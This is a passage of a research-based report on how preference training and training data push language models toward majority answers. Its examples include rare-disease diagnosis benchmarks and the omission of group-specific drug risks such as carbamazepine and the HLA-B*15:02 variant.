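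Slocum and colleagues extend the result to questions with several answers. Their example is a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the raters had these preferences and the model started out neutral, training at β = 0.1 would put more than 99.99% of the probability on a higher minimum wage, and the model would almost never give the answers chosen by the other 45%.

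### When the formula applies

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Developers usually stop well before that point, and a real model cannot adjust each answer independently of the others. The formula also assumes that developers pool all the raters, so a single pair of rewards has to represent people with opposite views. The figures in the table are therefore predictions about an idealised process, not measurements of a chatbot.

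Real models give less varied answers after preference training. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained this way for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it often reused the same name for the doctor and the same relative. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions got answers with the same meaning every time researchers asked them. Many of these questions have one correct answer, so this repetition is not necessarily a problem.

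Researchers disagree about which stage of training narrows a model's answers. The TruthfulQA experiment traced the narrowing to preference training and found that the earlier stage, in which models imitate examples of good answers, preserved variety. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found almost the reverse. They followed two families of small models through training, had each version write short stories, and used an outside model to measure how predictable the stories were. Nearly all of the increase in predictability came from imitating examples, and preference training added nothing further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can increase or reduce variety, and that some models vary their answers too much. The formula may still describe preference training correctly, but it does not account for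 all of the narrowing.

Slocum and colleagues also give a reason to want some sharpening. Raters get tired, misread answers and click the wrong button. In a dataset from some of the study's experiments, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was random error. Sharpening removes such errors the way a majority vote does. If 80% of raters prefer the answer that antibiotics do not cure colds, nobody benefits from a chatbot that says they do 20% of the time.

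But the training data does not show why the raters disagreed. An 80/20 split looks the same whether one rater in five made a mistake or believes that a daughter should give up her job to care for her father. The standard method sharpens the split by the same amount in both cases. Slocum and colleagues propose a variant, Soft Preference Learning, that lets developers control the sharpening separately.

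### Do raters prefer familiar text?

The derivation takes the raters' preferences as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters already tend to prefer typical answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and believe what is easy to read. If raters do the same, they will favour conventional answers even when an unusual one is just as good.

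*Verbalized Sampling* tested this with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The study compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that had equal correctness scores. It measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a model fresh from pretraining gave to its text. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. In the paper's regression, raising an answer's typicality relative to the other answer from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above increased its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

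A second test used four preference datasets and five models that had not had preference training. The models gave the higher probability to the answer that raters preferred in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In one dataset, the ratings came from GPT-4 instead of people.

The correlation is convincing, but its cause is less certain. Raters may have preferred typical answers because they were clearer or better organised, which a score for correctness would not capture.

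The effect on a trained model is even harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues add the raters' taste to the reward as α times the logarithm of the answer's starting probability, where α (alpha) is the strength of the taste. Training then raises the starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, before accounting for quality. They estimated α at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with another. At α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, which would turn a 60/40 split between two equally good answers into 94/6.

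That calculation holds only for answers one token long. The researchers measured α using the average probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the same measurement implies a power of about 1.06, which barely changes the split. The study shows that raters favour typical text, but not that this preference is strong enough to make long answers one-sided.

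Developers increasingly use models as raters, and these also tend to favour predictable text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that model judges favour answers from their own family of models, and that 61% of this favouritism disappeared once the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to the judge. This could create a loop in which training makes a model's writing more predictable, and the same model, used as a judge, then rewards predictable writing even more.

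Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for this loop and did not find it. They had every version of their models judge pairs of short stories, and training never increased the preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. Because they used only ten story prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Their models were small and judged fiction, so models judging medical answers might behave differently.

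### Training on text that models wrote

Much of the text that models produce ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next models. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, cite an estimate that models had generated roughly 30% of the internet's content by 2025. If each model slightly over-represents common content, a series of models trained on one another's output could gradually lose the rarer content, an effect researchers call model collapse.

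Chance alone can eliminate a minority view when one model writes the training data for the next. Suppose 1% of documents express a view, and a model that reproduces this share exactly writes 100 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them contains the view, and a successor that learns only from those documents cannot recover it. A larger sample makes this loss very unlikely, but any sharpening, which makes common views even more likely to appear, raises the risk again. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, a view with a probability of 1% falls to about 0.01%, so it would appear in only about one of 10,000 documents.

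When researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the results become less varied, and rare material disappears before common material. Some of the most severe failures occur when each new model is trained only on text from the previous one, which is unrealistic. Developers normally keep their older human-written text and add to it, which preserves the rare material. Still, theoretical work and some experiments suggest that even about 1% model-written text can reduce the benefit of collecting more data once a corpus is large enough.

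The effect on particular communities is a prediction. Jarvis and colleagues argue that speakers of less common languages and people with marginalised views would lose the most, because their text is already scarce and expensive to replace. They also fear that software for removing model-written text could delete unusual human writing by mistake, much as the filters on C4 deleted African American English. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and they accept that the outcome may be better than the small-scale studies suggest. None of the studies they describe has measured a minority view or a rare disease fading from successive versions of a commercial chatbot.

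### Do models know more views than they express?

A model may give a one-sided answer because it never learned how divided people are, or because it can describe the division but does not reflect it in its own answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation.

Researchers gave three openly available models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, a survey of people in 66 countries and regions on subjects such as family, religion and politics. They told each model to respond as a typical person from one of these places and recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter, which determines the answer it picks. They also recorded the model's written estimate of the percentage of people who would choose each option.

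On 37% of questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one the model would have picked. The figure was 38% when the researchers did not name a country. In a further test, which used three other sets of opinion questions and also included commercial models such as GPT-4.1, the two options differed 28% of the time.

The models' written percentages were also much more evenly spread than the probabilities behind their answers. Liu and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and rises as the options become more equal. Average entropy was 0.77 for the people surveyed, 0.83 to 0.87 for the models' written percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the probabilities behind their answers. A model's written percentages could therefore show a divided country even when it put most of its probability on one option.

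However, the written percentages do not prove that the models have detailed knowledge of each country. They were no better than the models' own picks at identifying the most popular answer. They were also more even than real opinion, and a model with no information about a country can produce even percentages by hedging. One of the models, OLMo, had almost no Mongolian text in its training data, yet when the researchers named no country, its percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than opinion in all but one other country or region. Opinion in Mongolia is split almost evenly on many of the questions, so nearly equal percentages fit it well.

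The test also forced the models to choose a single letter, which people rarely ask of a chatbot. In an ordinary conversation, a user can ask how opinions are divided, and the model can often roughly describe the split. But the woman who asks only whether to give up her job to care for her father may get one side of the argument, even when the model could have described both.

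## Do chatbots miss rare diseases?

Models often miss rare diseases, and they miss the rarest ones most often. Eight models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers ranked the right disease first for fewer than one in 20 patients with an ultra-rare illness. Larger models do much better. In one evaluation, GPT-5 ranked the right rare disease first in 81% of cases once it had the patients' test results. But nearly all of this evidence comes from medical records and lists of findings rather than the short messages that patients type.

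### Why the common illness is usually the right guess

Suppose disease A affects 1 person in 100 and causes a certain symptom in 10% of them. Disease B affects 1 person in 50,000 and causes the same symptom in 90% of them. In a population of five million, 50,000 people have A, and 5,000 of them have the symptom. Only 100 have B, and 90 of them have the symptom. If nothing else causes the symptom, 5,000 of the 5,090 people who have it, or 98%, have A.

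A chatbot that always answers "A" is therefore right 98% of the time, which is the best it can do if it is given only the symptom and can give only one answer. But it misses all 90 people with B. Average accuracy across all patients hides this failure, so researchers test rare diseases separately.

The chatbot can help the people with B without ranking B first. Suppose that half of them also have a warning sign that only 2% of people with A have. Asking about this sign narrows the 5,090 people to 145, of whom 45 have B. Suppose also that a blood test detects 95% of people with B and gives a false alarm for 1% of people with A. Testing the 145 would find 43 people with B and produce one false alarm. Testing all 5,090 people would find about 86 with B but produce 50 false alarms.

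The other 45 people with B don't have the warning sign, so a good answer also includes when to see a doctor if the symptom does not go away. For the man with drooping eyelids and double vision, the chatbot would name myasthenia gravis and ask whether the weakness gets worse through the day. It would add that a blood test for certain antibodies can often confirm the disease, and that trouble breathing or swallowing needs urgent care. All of this fits in a short paragraph and is little burden to a man whose eyes are merely tired.

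### From rare to ultra-rare

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of how accuracy changes with prevalence, in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They drew 2,000 patients from a public collection of 10,374 records. Each record lists a patient's findings in standard medical terms, such as "seizures" or "short stature", and the confirmed diagnosis. The researchers looked up each disease's prevalence in Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000 and less rare if it affects more, and they analysed diseases of unknown prevalence separately. Each model received a patient's findings and listed five possible diseases in order, with its confidence in each.

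The table shows how often each system put the right disease first.

| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five models trained on medical text | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes | 21.2% | 13.3% |
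| Specialised retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Seven of the eight small models scored between 33% and 41% on less rare diseases, and the eighth did poorly on both these and ultra-rare diseases. Accuracy fell as diseases became rarer. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 45.8% on diseases that affect 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% on those that affect 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% on anything rarer. Even when all five suggestions were counted, the small models listed the right ultra-rare disease only 2% to 8% of the time.

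Model size made more difference than medical training. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters and did far better than any of the small models. The benefit of reasoning is smaller than it appears in the table, because with reasoning on, the model returned answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the patients without answers were harder cases. Among patients for whom the model answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points.

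To check whether ultra-rare diseases are just harder to recognise from a list of findings, the researchers gave the same lists to a retriever, a program that compares a patient's findings with a published profile of each of 8,553 diseases. It weights each finding by −log *f*, where *f* is the share of diseases that have the finding. With logarithms to base 10, a finding that occurs in one disease in ten has a weight of 1, and a finding that occurs in one disease in 1,000 has a weight of 3. Each disease has a single profile, however many people have it or write about it, so common diseases have no advantage. The retriever was right about 25.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, which suggests that the lists often contained enough information and the small models failed to use it.

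But 25.6% may be too high. One contributor's account created 98.7% of the patient records, and the same person wrote many of the disease profiles, so the retriever may sometimes match a patient with a profile based partly on that patient. The researchers had already removed findings that only the patient's own case report supported. A stricter correction, which they consider too harsh, lowers the score to 5.2%, level with the best small models and well below DeepSeek V4 Pro. The retriever scored 23% on 243 patients with ultra-rare diseases from three independent collections, but its scores on the individual collections ranged from 0% to 54%. The models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training data probably included many of the same case reports.

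### Answering only the surest cases

A hospital might try to cope with low accuracy by showing doctors only the answers a model is surest about. Jiang and colleagues explain why this cannot rescue a model that is seldom right. Let *p* be the share of all cases in which the model's first answer is correct, and *c* the share of cases it answers. Out of *N* cases, the model has *pN* correct answers available and gives *cN* answers. The number of correct answers it gives cannot be larger than either of these, so dividing by *cN* gives

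accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c)

The best small model on ultra-rare diseases, a version of Llama 3.1, had an accuracy (*p*) of 4.6%, so it was right for about 46 of every 1,000 patients. Even if its 100 most confident answers included all 46 correct ones, only 46% of those answers would be right. To be right half the time on a tenth of patients, a model needs a *p* of at least 5%. None of the small models reached 5%, but two of the five medical models and all the DeepSeek versions did.

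The models' real confidence scores are much less useful than perfect ones would be. Llama gave nearly all its answers similar scores, so the group it was most confident about contained 92% of the patients, and it was right about only 5% of them. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones about 90% of the time, but all its scores were much too high, exceeding its accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points on less rare diseases and 73 points on ultra-rare ones. A doctor who trusted these scores would get the least warning about patients with ultra-rare diseases, for whom the model was wrong most often.

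Confidence was a better guide to correctness in the larger models. For the 10% of patients with ultra-rare diseases where their confidence was highest, the DeepSeek versions were right 69% to 79% of the time, if ties in confidence are broken in the models' favour. The limit also depends on how success is defined. If the right disease can appear anywhere in a list of five, the formula rules out only four of the eight small models.

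### Rarity or a shortage of text?

A few well-known diseases account for much of the gap in accuracy between less rare and ultra-rare diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1, an inherited condition that causes growths on nerves, makes up 405 of the 1,167 less rare cases in the full collection, and the five most common diseases make up 60%, so a model that recognises those five will score well. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, regardless of how many patients had it, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from around 40% to around 10%, while their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stayed between 1% and 5%. The ratio between the two accuracies fell from roughly 9–25 to roughly 2–6.

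The remaining gap could have two causes that are hard to separate. Rare diseases affect few people, and people tend to write less about them, so models learn them poorly. The researchers could not measure how much text about each disease the models had seen, so they compared diseases with similar numbers of patients in the collection instead. The gap hardly changed, but one version of this comparison had only 13 pairs of diseases, and the number of patients in a collection is a crude guide to the amount of text in a training corpus.

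Jiang and colleagues also describe a contrary result from RareArena, a set of cases taken from published case reports. Its developers found no decline in accuracy as diseases became rarer, and attributed the differences in accuracy between diseases to how often medical papers mentioned them. Every disease in RareArena, even the rarest, has at least one published case report. Neither study isolates the effect of rarity.

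Changing the training text gives better evidence, because it doesn't change how many patients have each disease. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained one version of a model on real case reports and another on the same reports plus artificial cases, which other models wrote from databases of diseases and symptoms. The real reports covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding the artificial cases raised this to 32.8%. Accuracy on these diseases rose by 7.3 percentage points, the largest gain for any level of prevalence. A shortage of text therefore causes at least part of the problem, and developers can reduce that shortage.

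A system called MINT had a similar weakness. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MINT named the right disease first in 47.6% of cases when its specialised training had included the disease, and in only 7.0% when it had not. The unseen diseases may also have been harder to diagnose, but a system that looked up information did about twice as well on them, at 13.8%.

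### Why the scores vary so much

Nguyen and colleagues combined 15 studies that tested models on a total of 39,529 cases. On average, the models ranked the right rare disease first 43.3% of the time. This average is not a good guide to any particular chatbot, because most of the results came from GPT-4 and other older models, and the researchers rated every result at high risk of bias, usually because the test cases might have been in the training data.

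Scores depended heavily on the test cases. Models averaged 52.0% on RareBench, a widely used set of rare-disease cases, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, the source of Jiang and colleagues' patients. Ultra-rare diseases make up 29% of the diseases in RareBench and 53% in the Phenopacket Store. Prevalence can't explain the whole gap, because models scored only 16% to 20% on a third set with about the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench. That set had one patient for each disease, while parts of RareBench have many patients with the same disease.

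The form of the patient information also matters. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested their own model, RareSeek-R1, on full hospital notes and then on only the findings that software had extracted from them. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 19.2%. Full notes include scans, treatments and the order in which problems appeared, and much of this has no standard term.

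GPT-5's accuracy varied considerably between a study by Yang and colleagues and *RareLens*, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026). The *RareLens* team is different from the one that tested artificial cases.

| Study | What GPT-5 received | Right disease first |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Short lists of key findings (RareBench) | 35% |
| Chen and colleagues (RareLens) | History and examination from a first visit | 57% |
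| Yang and colleagues | Full notes from several hospitals | 58% |
| Chen and colleagues (RareLens) | First visit plus laboratory and scan results | 81% |

The two studies used different patients, but both RareLens figures come from the same 8,567 cases. Test results alone raised GPT-5's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

Full notes can also make the task too easy. In an example from Yang and colleagues, treatment with sildenafil points to pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare disease of the blood vessels in the lungs. But the doctor of a patient on sildenafil may already suspect that disease. RareSeek-R1 was right 47.5% of the time when given only the patient's main complaint, which suggests that some complaints were strong clues to the diagnosis or that the hospital saw a narrow range of diseases.

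Scores were much lower in a test built from an American hospital's records. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract findings and rare diseases from discharge notes, and four medical students checked the diseases. This left 145 patients with an average of 128 findings each, many of them probably unrelated to the rare disease. The test covered five openly available models, none of them among today's strongest. The best, Llama 3.3, identified about 20% of the diseases with its first guess and about 40% within its top ten. The patients' lists usually included at least one finding typical of the disease, so a complete lack of clues doesn't explain most of the failures.

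Differences in input help explain why studies disagree about whether language models beat older diagnostic software. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, concluded that the older tools were still ahead. Their test used expert-prepared lists of findings, the form such tools need. When Yang and colleagues gave Exomiser, one of the older tools, lists that software had extracted from hospital notes, it was right 5.7% of the time.

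### Giving the model tools

In the studies Nguyen and colleagues combined, models alone were right 35.4% of the time. Systems that also looked up information, worked through several steps or had further training on medical cases were right 52.5% of the time. Four papers tested systems with and without these additions on the same cases, and the additions improved accuracy in all four, by 4.5 to 36 percentage points.

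*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepRare, the best-known of these systems. DeepRare is agentic, meaning that its models plan a series of steps and call on other software to carry them out. It can use more than 40 tools and up-to-date medical sources. Current sources are important because a model cannot have learned about a disease first described after its training ended, and researchers describe 260 to 280 new rare diseases a year, according to a 2025 preprint of the same paper.

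DeepRare put the right disease first in 29% to 73% of cases, depending on the test set. Genetic data raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 69.1% in one comparison. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that ten specialists checked DeepRare's references for 180 cases and rated them 95.4% accurate on average. They weren't rating the diagnoses, so a wrong diagnosis can still come with genuine references.

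RARE Daily's *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026) reports that DeepRare also outperformed experienced specialists at identifying diseases from complex lists of symptoms. It did less well in a comparison by a competing team. On records from three Chinese hospitals, DeepRare's accuracy was 21 to 35 percentage points lower than that of RaDaR, the model that Chen and colleagues trained partly on artificial cases. RaDaR read the full notes, while DeepRare worked from a list of findings and lost some of the information along the way. When the researchers gave RaDaR only a list, its accuracy at one hospital fell from 67% to 35%. (These figures count an answer as correct if the right disease is anywhere in the top five.)

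### Do models suspect a rare disease at all?

Most of these tests use only patients who have a rare disease, and in some the researchers tell the model this. Eiz AlDin and colleagues, for example, asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. A model that follows this instruction can't give a common explanation such as "tired eyes", so we can't tell from its score whether it would normally assume a common illness.

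The RareLens study comes closer to testing this. Chen and colleagues assembled 42,836 cases of rare disease and 114,689 other cases, and asked 16 models to estimate each patient's risk of having a rare disease from the first visit alone. GPT-5's area under the curve was 0.905, which means it gave a randomly chosen patient with a rare disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without one about 90% of the time. A model that always assumed the common illness would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

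This is good evidence that GPT-5 can recognise signs of a rare disease when someone asks it to look for them. But the score may overstate its ability, because many of the cases came from a search for published reports of rare diseases and many others from hospital records, so a model might partly have learned to tell the two kinds of document apart. Also, a patient who asks why his eyelids droop doesn't ask for the probability of a rare disease.

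Even a good screening tool produces many false alarms when few patients have a rare disease. The researchers' screening model, RareAlert, detected 77.8% of the rare-disease cases and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others. In the study, 27% of the cases were rare diseases, and 82% of the model's warnings were correct. If 5% of people had a rare disease, the model would flag 39 of the 50 affected people in every 1,000 and 62 of the 950 others, so only 39% of its warnings would be correct. A chatbot that mentioned rare diseases as readily would worry many people unnecessarily, though it could limit the harm by suggesting a simple next step instead of announcing a diagnosis.

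### How do doctors compare?

Doctors miss rare diseases too. In a separate part of the RareLens study, 23 doctors read 371 rare-disease cases and 916 others. They recognised 36.9% of the rare-disease cases using only information from the first visit, and 56.9% when they could see RareLens's output after making their own assessment. RareLens alone recognised 78.4%, so doctors did not act on all of its correct warnings.

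Yang and colleagues asked nine doctors to diagnose 110 patients with rare neurological or metabolic diseases from the patients' medical notes. Junior doctors put the right disease first 37.6% of the time, mid-level doctors 47.9% and senior doctors 57.6%. The model RareSeek-R1 scored 47.3%, or 58.2% when it could consult a database of genes, symptoms and diseases. Two weeks later the doctors read the same notes again with the model's reasoning beside them, and their scores rose to 54.5%, 59.7% and 67.0%. No group of doctors repeated the task without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

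A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that a specialised model can help. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 84 doctors from 28 hospitals to use either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. Each doctor diagnosed five cases from their own specialty, and 76 finished. Those with RaDaR were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those with search alone, and took no longer. Without any help, both groups had scored between 11% and 14%.

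RaDaR also made doctors more confident in their wrong diagnoses. Doctors who used it had high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the other group. The trial used written cases, so it does not show whether patients would get the right tests or treatment sooner. It also did not compare RaDaR with an ordinary chatbot.

Patients with rare diseases usually wait years for a diagnosis. The RareLens study cites an average delay of 4.7 years and the RaDaR study 6.2 years, while Zhao and colleagues put it at more than five years. Some of this time is spent waiting for appointments, referrals and tests, and a better first guess would only partly shorten that wait.

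To estimate how much time a model could save, Chen and colleagues ran RaDaR on the records of 113 patients, visit by visit. In 61% of cases, it listed the right disease before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. The average lead was 1.9 months. The search for a diagnosis had lasted almost four years, mostly before the patients reached the hospitals in the study, so an earlier warning might have saved more time. But RaDaR could list up to ten diseases at every visit, and the researchers did not measure how much time doctors would have lost on the wrong ones.

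Diagnostic software had shown similar promise before chatbots existed. Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, tested Ada DX, a program that calculates the probability of diseases from symptoms. In 50 of 93 cases, the program listed the right disease among its top five suggestions before doctors diagnosed it. Some of the researchers worked for the company that made Ada DX.

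### What would a patient be told?

Research on what chatbots tell patients mostly starts after the diagnosis. Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *An Underexplored Frontier*, looked for studies of how models inform people about rare diseases and found only 12, all of which tested ChatGPT. Nine used prepared sets of questions, and most judged the answers mainly on accuracy. In one study, experts rated answers to 28 questions about narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder. Good answers to such questions help people who know they have narcolepsy, but someone who only knows that she keeps falling asleep at work would not know to ask about it.

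Patients also tend to leave things out. Jiang and colleagues imitated this by removing the most informative findings from their lists. Removing 30% of the findings lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases from 18.6% to 5.6% with reasoning off, and the retriever's from 25.6% to 16.6%. This is a harsh test, because patients may well mention their strangest symptom first. But it shows how much a model's answer can depend on a few details, some of which a chatbot might recover by asking follow-up questions.

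*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) mentions a news report about a family who used ChatGPT to identify a relative's rare neurological disease, which doctors had long misdiagnosed. The family gave it clinical data from the patient's doctors, which many people who ask about a symptom don't have. This case is also weak evidence of how often chatbots succeed, because families who get a wrong answer rarely make the news.

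The newest general models in these studies are GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and companies have since released stronger ones. The small models' score of 4.6% is therefore a poor guide to what a leading chatbot can do now. The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are more relevant, but these models were also tested on clinical information rather than on patients' own messages, which would include common and rare illnesses in their usual proportions.

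## Do chatbots leave out risks that affect only some groups?

Chatbots do leave out risks that matter mainly to particular groups. Asked about the health of Hmong Americans, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 often failed to mention that Hmong women have a high rate of cervical cancer. The available studies don't reliably measure how often this happens. They also don't show that the training data causes it, because omission is the most common serious error in models' medical advice generally.

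### True for most readers, dangerous for a few

Suppose a complete answer about a drug contains ten points, and a chatbot's answer contains six of them with no mistakes. The chatbot's answer has 100% precision because everything in it is right, but 60% recall because it leaves out four points.

A chatbot with majority skew keeps the points that apply to most people, so the same people lose out each time, whereas if the four missing points were random, every user would sometimes lose something. Preference training may make this skew worse. If a warning matters to 2% of people, about 98 in 100 raters have no personal reason to prefer the answer that includes it, and some will prefer the shorter answer without it.

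Leaving out a risk is sometimes reasonable, because many drugs have dozens of known side effects and an answer that listed them all would make the important ones hard to notice. A risk to a small group is most worth mentioning when it is severe and the user can easily avoid it.

### Is carbamazepine safe?

Carbamazepine treats epilepsy, bipolar disorder and trigeminal neuralgia, which causes stabbing facial pain. In an invented example, a woman whose doctor has suggested it for facial pain asks a chatbot whether it is safe. The chatbot replies that most people take it without serious problems, that it can cause drowsiness, nausea and double vision, and that she should see a doctor if she gets a rash. This is all true, but the answer omits that a genetic test can show whether she has a much higher risk of a potentially fatal reaction.

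In this reaction, the outer layer of the skin comes away. Doctors call it Stevens–Johnson syndrome when it affects up to 10% of the skin and toxic epidermal necrolysis when it affects more than 30%. *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine* (Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues, 2026), a British guideline, puts the death rate at up to 5% for the first and over 30% for the second. It reports that the reaction affects about 1 in 400 Han Chinese people who take carbamazepine and 1 in 20,000 Europeans, a fifty-fold difference. The boxed warning on the American label, published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives a smaller gap, with an estimated 1 to 6 cases per 10,000 new users in countries with mainly White populations and about ten times as many in some Asian countries.

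Even at the higher rate, 399 of 400 Han Chinese patients do not have the reaction, so the chatbot's statement that most people have no serious problems is also true of the high-risk group.

Much of the difference comes from a gene variant called HLA-B\*15:02. HLA genes produce proteins that display fragments on the surface of cells, where the immune system can detect them. In some people with this variant, carbamazepine causes immune cells to attack the skin. Galloway and colleagues cite a study of Thai patients who took the drug for nerve pain, in which 32 of 34 people with the reaction carried the variant, compared with 7 of 40 in the control group.

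Biswas, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of the Prevalence of the HLA‐B\*15:02 Allele*, collected figures on how common the variant is in Asia. Their figures count copies of the gene, not people. Everyone has two copies, one from each parent, and a single copy of the variant is enough to raise the risk. If a share *q* of all copies are the variant, and a person's two copies are independent of each other, the share of people who carry it is

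carriers = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

The last column of the table uses this formula. The European range comes from Galloway and colleagues.

| Place | Share of gene copies | Rough share of people who carry the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 22% | 39% |
| Vietnam | 13.5% | 25% |
| Hong Kong | 9.3% | 18% |
| Thailand | 8.4% | 16% |
| China | 5.4% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 4.4% | 9% |
| India | 2.1% | 4% |
| South Korea | 1.5% | 3% |
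| Japan | under 1% | under 2% |
| Europe | 0–1% | 0–2% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The one for the Philippines comes from only 50 people.

### Who should have the test?

Official advice differs on who should have the test. The American label tells doctors to screen patients with ancestry in populations where the variant is common. UKCPA's *Carbamazepine*, a reference page from Britain's clinical pharmacy association, cites 2008 advice from the British drug regulator to screen people of Han Chinese, Hong Kong Chinese or Thai origin. The new guideline from Galloway and colleagues recommends testing everyone who is about to start the drug or has taken it for less than three months, whatever their ancestry. Taiwan, Thailand, Singapore and Hong Kong require screening, according to *Drug Allergy Pharmacogenetics* (Nalabothu, Krantz and colleagues, 2026).

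Screening appears to work. In a study of 4,855 Han Chinese patients, doctors tested everyone and kept the 372 carriers off carbamazepine. None of the 4,120 patients who then took the drug had the reaction. At earlier rates, about ten would have. The study had no untested group for comparison, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, most carriers would never have had the reaction. The earlier rate was 0.23%, so if all 4,855 patients had taken the drug, about 11 would have reacted. Even if all 11 were carriers, they would make up only 3% of the 372 carriers. This is the test's positive predictive value, the chance that a person who tests positive would have the reaction. UKCPA cites a Dutch expert group's range of 1.8% to 7.7%. Doctors still tell carriers to avoid the drug because the reaction is so dangerous and other drugs are usually available.

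Because the predictive value is low, doctors must test many people to prevent one case. The figures above imply about 435 tests per case prevented. Galloway and colleagues cite an estimate of 461 for Asian patients, and Nalabothu and colleagues give 1,000.

A negative result doesn't rule out a reaction either. Another variant, HLA-A\*31:01, found in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, raises the risk of a different severe reaction that can damage the liver and other organs. The British guideline recommends testing for both variants and a third, so the woman in the example could benefit from the test even if her whole family is European.

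A better answer would tell her to ask her doctor about genetic testing before she starts, and to go to hospital immediately if she gets a severe rash with blisters or ulcers. It would add that severe skin reactions are very unlikely after the first three months. This advice fits in three sentences and would be useful to a user of any ancestry, so the chatbot would not need to know hers.

Testing could leave her in pain for longer, because results can take five to seven days and family doctors in Britain have few other drugs to offer for this kind of pain. Galloway and colleagues say a patient and doctor may decide together to start treatment at once, taking the patient's ancestry into account, but she can't take part in that decision if nobody has told her about the test.

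### Why ancestry is only a rough guide

A chatbot could instead give the warning only to users who say they are Asian, but this would be a poor rule. Biswas and colleagues found that, within China, the variant's share of gene copies ranged from 0% in a Tibetan group to 35.8% among the Bulang people of Yunnan. In India it ranged from 0% among Parsis on the west coast to 14.2% in a sample from the north-east. A Japanese user would get the warning despite being little more likely than a European to carry this variant.

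The rule would also miss carriers elsewhere. Biswas and colleagues cite an estimate of 483 million carriers of East or South Asian ancestry and 3 million other carriers worldwide. Galloway and colleagues assume that a European with the variant faces the same risk as a carrier from South-East Asia. They also point out that patients may not know their ancestry or may choose not to disclose it.

### One label for many groups

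The label "Asian" hides differences in many other health risks. *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that 12.6% of Indian and Pakistani Americans have type 2 diabetes, compared with 7.6% of White Americans and 4.3% of Chinese Americans. An average for all Asian Americans would be too low for Indian and Pakistani Americans and too high for Chinese Americans.

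The researchers tested whether a model could tell such groups apart. Between August and October 2024, they asked GPT-3.5 to list important health issues for a member of each of 21 Asian American groups, including Bangladeshi and Vietnamese, and for an "Asian American" in general. They collected 1,000 answers for each. Software extracted the name of each condition, and three people merged different names for the same condition.

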